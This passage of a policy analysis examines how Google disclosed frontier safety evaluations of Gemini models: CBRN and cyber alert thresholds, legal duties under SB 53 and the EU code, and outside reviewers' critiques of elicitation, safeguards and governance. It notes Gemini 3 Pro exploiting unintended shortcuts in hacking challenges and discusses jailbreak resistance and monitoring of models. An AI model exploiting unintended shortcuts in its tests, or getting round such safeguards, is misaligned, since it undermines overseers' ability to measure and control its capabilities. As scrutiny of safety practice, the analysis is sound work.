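| Numerical CBRN threshold | None | Probably not |
| CBRN threat models | To prevent misuse | Mostly |
| Names of outside testers | None | Perhaps for some CBRN testers |
| Performance of the safeguards | None | For details of the methods, less so for overall results |
| Safety case for Deep Think | None | For parts of it |

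Google has a good reason to keep its hacking challenges secret, because a model trained on the solutions would get a misleadingly high score. That reason doesn't apply to the score that triggers an alert. Knowing that the threshold is, for example, 3 of the 12 hard challenges wouldn't improve a hacker's skills.

A better argument against publishing a number is that Google's experts look at more than the score, and a fixed threshold could make it awkward for them to raise an alert about a model that scores below it but looks dangerous in other ways. Google could avoid this by stating that a score above the number always triggers an alert and that experts can still raise one for a model below it. For CBRN, there may be no number to publish, because expert judgment was one of the main reasons for the Deep Think alert. In that case, Google could describe the kind of finding that is enough to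 trigger an alert.

Most of the industry is just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because companies used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. But xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Seoul text also includes the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but doesn't specify who should be able to do so. If the public is included, Google's alert thresholds fail this test.

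Keeping the testers' names secret is harder to defend after Google gave three of them to a magazine. A group that holds records of a model's most dangerous answers about weapons might reasonably want to stay anonymous, but Google could explain the omission and name the others.

Publishing results on safeguards involves a trade-off. If Google announced that its filters missed a third of dangerous requests, it would encourage attackers to try. But attackers can discover a weak filter on their own, and the public has no safe way to check how well the filters work. Google could publish the figure after fixing the weakness, or report only how much the safeguards reduced the uplift that experts found.

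The safety case presumably contains parts of the threat models, so Google couldn't publish all of it. A redacted version could include the main steps of the argument and how much risk Google thought would remain. The Seoul text provides for sharing the rest with trusted bodies. Google has not reported showing the Deep Think safety case to any government, and its framework didn't require it to.

### What the law now requires

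Some disclosure has been mandatory since January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. The law applies to large developers of "frontier" models, which it defines mainly by the computing power used to train them. These developers must publish a report by the day they deploy a new frontier model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

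Under this law, if 2.5 Pro had met the computing threshold, Google would have needed a report by 25 March 2025 that covered outside testing, which its first card left out. Google would also have had to explain its redactions. In 2025 it gave a reason only for withholding the threat models.

The law would not have guaranteed an earlier disclosure of the alert. Developers have to summarize only the assessments they have made, so if Google hadn't finished its cyber tests by 25 March, it could have cited its tests on Gemini 2.0. The definition of "deploy" also excludes releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have tried to claim that exception for an "experimental" release, though a release to hundreds of millions of users would have been hard to justify as an evaluation.

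The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter in substance but requires less public disclosure. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Google did so in 2025. For its most capable models, a signatory has to give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report by the time of release. It may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one on time. It has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

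The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, except when a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Under this rule, Google would probably have had to arrange outside testing of 2.5 Pro before March or explain to the regulator why it hadn't.

Neither 2025 alert came under the EU AI Act's rules when Google announced it. The Act's duties for such models began on 2 August 2025, one day after Google released Deep Think, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Gemini 3 Pro was the first of the three models released under the new duties, though the AI Office couldn't impose fines until August 2026. Google's report on that model uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", so Google may have written it partly with the EU rules in mind.

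California's and Europe's rules both require a company to explain how it sets and applies its risk thresholds, but neither clearly requires it to publish the test score that triggers an internal alert. In California, Google could comply by publishing a summary of its results and a general description of the threshold. In Europe, the regulator might see the score without the public seeing it.

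## How outside reviewers judged the evidence and the response

Google hasn't published the scores that trigger its alerts, so reviewers without inside access have to judge its claims from its documents. Several conclude that these documents don't show why Google placed its models below the CCLs. None argues that a model tested in 2025 had reached a CCL.

### What the reviewers examined

The broadest review is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from SaferAI, a research organization that specializes in risk management, is narrower. It compares the written rules of twelve companies with practice in industries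 such as aviation and nuclear power.

Two reviews cover the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how fully Google, OpenAI and Anthropic described their chemical and biological benchmarks. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines whether the published results justify the companies' conclusions. The blogger thezvi did much the same for Gemini 3 Pro.

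| Review | What it examined | Result for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety practices of nine companies | C overall, C+ for risk assessment, C for its safety framework |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Twelve frameworks, without model cards | 20% overall; the median was 18% and the best score 34% |
| Reed and colleagues | Reporting of benchmarks on 2.5 Pro | Met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any test, at least in part |
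| AI Lab Watch | Reasoning from test results on 2.5 Pro | CBRN conclusion unexplained; cyber results low enough to suggest safety |
| thezvi | Safety documents on Gemini 3 Pro | No severe-risk problem with the model, but key information withheld |

The overall grades are of little use for judging the alerts, because they also cover unrelated subjects. The Future of Life Institute's grades, for example, include military work, whistleblowing and whether a company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence. Rankings can also change depending on which evidence reviewers count. SaferAI gives Meta 21 percent and Google 20, but notes that AI Lab Watch gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5. SaferAI counts only the commitments in a company's framework, while AI Lab Watch also considers the company's research and model cards.

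The reviewers aren't fully independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assessed frameworks, and a member of its panel works at GovAI, as do Reed and Righetti. When several reviews make the same complaint about Google's thresholds, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. But the complaint is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a document contains a threshold.

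### An unsupported conclusion can still be true

AI Lab Watch gives the example of another company, Meta, which tested a model's hacking ability and concluded from the low scores that the model wasn't dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, and on one set the score rose from 5 to 100 percent. AI Lab Watch believes the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't support that conclusion.

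Most of the criticism of Google is of this kind, and it is most persuasive where it concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro and CBRN weapons. As evidence, Google published six multiple-choice results and a short description of its open-ended testing. Google's own reasoning implies that multiple-choice results are reassuring only if the scores are low.

Google compared 2.5 Pro's test scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues looked up how human experts had done on the same tests. The model beat the experts on three of the six and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test. But even without that test, the results give no reason to think the model lacked expert knowledge.

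Google's conclusion therefore depended on the open-ended questions, for which it published no grades. AI Lab Watch notes that readers can't tell whether Google thought 2.5 Pro was weaker than a human expert or thought the model would be safe even if it was stronger.

Reed and colleagues left red-teaming out of their study because the reporting standard they used covers only benchmarks. Their low score for Google fairly reflects how the company described its multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't show that the tests Google relied on most were bad.

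The best evidence in Google's favor is a later, outside laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Its results are imprecise, but they make Google's verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro more plausible than the model card alone did.

AI Lab Watch was less critical of the cyber evidence. It thought Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were low enough to suggest that the model wasn't dangerous, although Google hadn't disclosed a threshold. That judgment doesn't apply to Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. thezvi thinks Gemini 3 Pro probably gives attackers substantial help and that Google is playing this down. He bases this on the jump in the score and on Anthropic's reports of real attacks carried out with AI.

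Those attacks involved other models, so they are only indirect evidence about Gemini. They weaken one defense of Google's verdict, that hacking exercises are too artificial to be good evidence about real operations. Still, thezvi and Google may agree about the level itself. "Substantial" help could fall short of the additional harm at severe scale that the CCL requires, and he also writes that he sees no frontier safety problem with the model. His main objection is that Google's report makes it hard to tell whether there is one.

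Google and thezvi disagree about the two unintended shortcuts that Gemini 3 Pro found in the hacking challenges. Google treated them as a scoring question, while he thinks they make the result more troubling. He has a point, since real attackers look for routes that the defenders overlooked. But Google had already given the model full credit, so his reading changes only how to interpret the score of 11.

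### Missing pass marks

Reed and colleagues searched the three companies' documents for "falsification" conditions, which state what results would have led a company to a different conclusion, and found none. The Future of Life Institute was still asking Google for measurable thresholds in July 2026, so the later documents hadn't settled the matter.

Unless a company says in advance which results would count, it can explain away almost any result afterward. This is thezvi's complaint about Google's move from the old hacking challenges to the new ones. Google may have been sincere, but a reader can't tell which result would have led it to conclude that a model had reached the CCL.

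Google's best defense is that no single test measures the danger, so experts have to weigh several kinds of evidence. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to work this way. They recommend that a company publish in advance which results would indicate a substantially higher risk, without binding itself to act on them. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google could have written that completing some number of the 13 end-to-end attacks, such as 2, would make it reconsider. Such a statement would leave room for judgment and show readers when Google had changed its mind.

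Anthropic publishes thresholds for many of its tests, but AI Lab Watch criticizes it almost as sharply as it criticizes Google. It calls at least two of those thresholds "absurd" and says Anthropic mostly doesn't explain what the others mean or which results determined its conclusions. An argument connecting test results to a level of danger would help readers most, and a threshold is useful only as part of that argument.

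### Whether the tests brought out the models' full ability

Google's own scores are the clearest example of weak elicitation. According to AI Lab Watch, Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt at each task. When Google later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the same model scored about 0.72, almost five times as high.

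Allowing several attempts is more realistic here, because a researcher can run a model repeatedly and keep the best result. Google had corrected the error of allowing only one attempt on such tasks, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still making it when AI Lab Watch wrote its review.

The same error can't have had much effect on Google's hacking tests, where one success in dozens of attempts was enough. Missing tools are a more serious concern in those tests, because an attacker could have connected 2.5 Pro to the kinds of tools that Google gave only to Gemini 3 Pro. Google's early cyber scores were therefore probably too low to reflect what attackers could achieve. The Gemini 3 Pro report partly answers the criticism by listing the tools and the number of attempts.

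The main doubt about Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN results is whether refusals lowered them. The Future of Life Institute credits the three leading companies with using "helpful-only" models, versions trained to answer instead of refusing, and Google tested Deep Think without its new safeguards. But the institute describes the three companies together, so its praise doesn't settle the question for Gemini 3 Pro.

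None of the documents that Reed and colleagues examined fully described its elicitation methods. They suspect that companies withhold details to avoid helping attackers or giving away commercially valuable techniques. They propose that the company show the full details to an independent party, which would then state publicly whether the work followed good practice. Google could do this without publishing any of its prompts.

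### Could anyone repeat the assessment?

Outsiders can rerun some of the biology benchmarks on a released Gemini model, as long as its safeguards don't interfere. They can't repeat the rest of the assessment because the hacking challenges and open-ended questions are private, and Google hasn't released the scenarios that the fifteen experts used to examine Deep Think.

Most of this secrecy is reasonable, and a useful check doesn't require exact repetition. Google could give a second group of experts the same transcripts and publish how often the two groups agreed. Readers would have some reason to trust the verdict if both groups placed the model below the CCL in nearly every scenario. Frequent disagreement would mean that the verdict depended largely on whom Google had asked. The standard that Reed and colleagues apply similarly includes reporting the level of agreement between the people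 who grade a model's answers.

Without an independent check, outside databases repeat Google's claims. The *Gemini* entry in the MIT AI Agent Index, a catalog of AI products, records Google's conclusion that 2.5 Pro had not reached the CBRN or cyber CCL. It doesn't mention that the model had set off the cyber alert. Someone who relied on the entry would learn only the reassuring part of the result, and wouldn't know that nobody outside Google had confirmed it.

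The Gemini 3 Pro report mentions tests of the safeguards but gives no results, and thezvi also criticizes it for citing a laboratory trial without any figures. The report therefore falls short of the description on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page, which says that readers can see the "full results" of its evaluations in its safety reports.

Hong and colleagues have very probably answered the second complaint since then, but the first still stands. Google published even less for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card contains only a summary of the framework tests. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi paraphrases that summary as "nothing to see here".

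### Launching Deep Think under doubt

Google's hardest decision in 2025 was to release Deep Think while it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CBRN level. The main reviews barely discuss this decision. AI Lab Watch and Reed et al. examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, SaferAI excluded model cards from its review, and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their findings are still relevant to whether the decision was proportionate.

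The argument for the launch is that if Google's safeguards were good enough for a model at the CCL, it didn't matter much whether Deep Think had reached it.

Everything then depends on the safeguards. To take invented figures, suppose there was a 30 percent chance that Deep Think had reached the CCL and a 20 percent chance that the safeguards were inadequate for such a model. If the two are independent, the chance that Google released a dangerous model without adequate protection was

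0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent

A reader who trusts the safeguards more might put the second figure at 2 percent, which gives 0.6 percent. Google has published nothing that would help anyone choose between the two.

Google hasn't said whether it would accept a risk of 6 percent or 0.6 percent. SaferAI gave Google 10 percent for how clearly it defines the risk it will tolerate, because Google's framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without explaining the terms. SaferAI also found that none of the twelve companies it rated had shown in advance that their safeguards were sufficient, though Google's score of 25 percent on that point was among the highest.

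Google limited Deep Think in the Gemini app to subscribers to its Ultra plan, with a fixed number of requests a day, The Decoder reported. This reduced the number of possible attackers, and paying customers are presumably easier to identify than anonymous users. A determined group could still have bought a subscription, so these limits support the case for the launch but don't settle it.

A more cautious company could have kept the model limited to selected testers until the further analysis was finished. Google later said that this analysis had placed Deep Think below the CCL, so by its account a delay would have prevented no harm. But Google didn't have that result in August, so it doesn't show that the launch was right. The launch was defensible if Google had good evidence that the safeguards worked, but outsiders can't judge this because Google published none.

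Reviewers are more critical of how Google would handle a more dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute reports a panelist's judgment that Google has effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and recommends that Google restore them. In July 2026, Helen King promised that Google would not launch such a model without appropriate mitigations. That is the closest thing to a reply, but an executive's remark to a journalist is easier to abandon than a written rule.

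### Safeguards and security

Several reviewers find Google's cyber safeguards too vague. thezvi regards the words "may include" in the Gemini 3 Pro report as defensive corporate language. SaferAI found the same phrase in the framework but still gave Google 50 percent for how precisely it defines such measures, tied for the highest score with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42. No company scored above 10 percent for measurable targets, such as a limit on the share of jailbreaks that succeed.

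Google was about as vague as its best competitors. That is a limited defense, because Google had reported a cyber alert and so had a specific danger to address. The Argon report of October 2026 answered part of the criticism by listing the kinds of classifiers and monitors in use. It came about 17 months after Google first mentioned its response plan.

In an independent comparison of safeguards by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, which thezvi cites, Gemini 3 Pro did worse overall than its main American competitors.

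Google called the same model its "most secure" yet. Both claims can be true, because Google was comparing the model with its own earlier ones. In the model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a later and smaller model, Google DeepMind lists jailbreak resistance among the known limitations and says it recently strengthened its frontier safety mitigations.

Reviewers were more positive about the protection of model weights. SaferAI scored Google at 75 percent for describing its security goals, because the framework assigns a RAND level to each CCL and gives reasons. The Future of Life Institute also calls this mapping sound. But neither could judge whether Security Level 2 was enough for Deep Think. SaferAI checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is well designed, and the institute says companies rarely disclose enough for it to assess the security of their weights.

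Google dealt with the strongest criticism of Level 2, that it leaves out insiders, by adopting Level 2+ in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, calls the change especially valuable because people increasingly see insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. This is Google's most complete answer to any of the criticisms, at least on paper. It came more than eight months after the launch of Deep Think, and Google hasn't said whether its security already met the higher standard by then.

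### Who can overrule Google's own judgment?

Google decided that the 2.5 models were below the cyber CCL, wrote the safety case for Deep Think and had its own council review it. Reviewers consider this lack of outside control one of the weakest parts of its approach. SaferAI gave Google 12 percent for governance, the third-lowest score of the twelve companies, and gave Anthropic 49 percent.

The score is somewhat harsh because SaferAI looked only at the framework, so Google got no credit for saying in the Deep Think card that its Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed the safety case. But a council that reviews a safety case doesn't necessarily have the power to stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute writes that it remains unclear which body inside Google can halt a deployment independently of executives.

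Google added a section on governance to its framework in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the section mentions responsibilities and escalation procedures but doesn't state who can block a model or what happens when internal teams disagree. The criticism therefore remains unanswered, though Google could answer it in a paragraph without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

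One of the Future of Life Institute's panelists noted that Google has "no formal audit", and the institute added that Google's payments to its outside testers limit their independence. Google DeepMind says it involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice to Google.

A company's control over what outside evaluators publish is a stronger objection than its paying them, since somebody has to pay for weeks of expert work. SaferAI scored all twelve companies zero on whether they had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

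Some companies have gone further than Google in other respects. G42 promises annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic planned outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. It has since said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. An audit of procedures wouldn't have settled the question about Deep Think, because a company can follow every step of its framework and still misjudge how dangerous a model is.

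For a safety case, the reviewer would need to see the threat models and the red-teaming results and be free to publish a verdict. The attestation that Reed and colleagues suggest for elicitation would also work here.

### Where reviewers gave Google credit

The reviewers' standards are deliberately high, and most of Google's competitors do worse. The Future of Life Institute gave Google the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, though it found Google's model cards slightly less detailed than theirs. Five of the other six companies received an F or a D-. Google's overall grade rose from a C- (1.76) in the institute's July 2025 edition to a C (2.01) a year later, although changes to the indicators could explain part of the difference.

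Reviewers could criticize Google in such detail partly because it had published more than some other companies did. Reed and colleagues chose its document on Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was among the most detailed available in spring 2025, when some companies had released no safety report for their best models. They also credit Google with including confidence intervals for its virology results, which Anthropic and OpenAI had not done. These intervals help readers judge whether a small gain between two models is real.

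The same is true of the alerts. No rule required Google to tell the public that 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had crossed internal warning levels, or to admit that it couldn't rule out a CCL. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have kept quiet, and a reviewer who penalized the admission would encourage other companies to keep quiet. Google still deserves some credit, though less because it was late with 2.5 Pro.

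Reviewers also praise the range of dangers that Google considers. SaferAI found that Google was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four risk areas SaferAI had suggested, including harmful manipulation. thezvi agrees that manipulation belongs on the list but thinks Google tests for it badly. He also accepts Google's conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was well below the alert threshold for AI research. Google published its scores in that domain next to human results, which allowed a persistent critic to check its reasoning.
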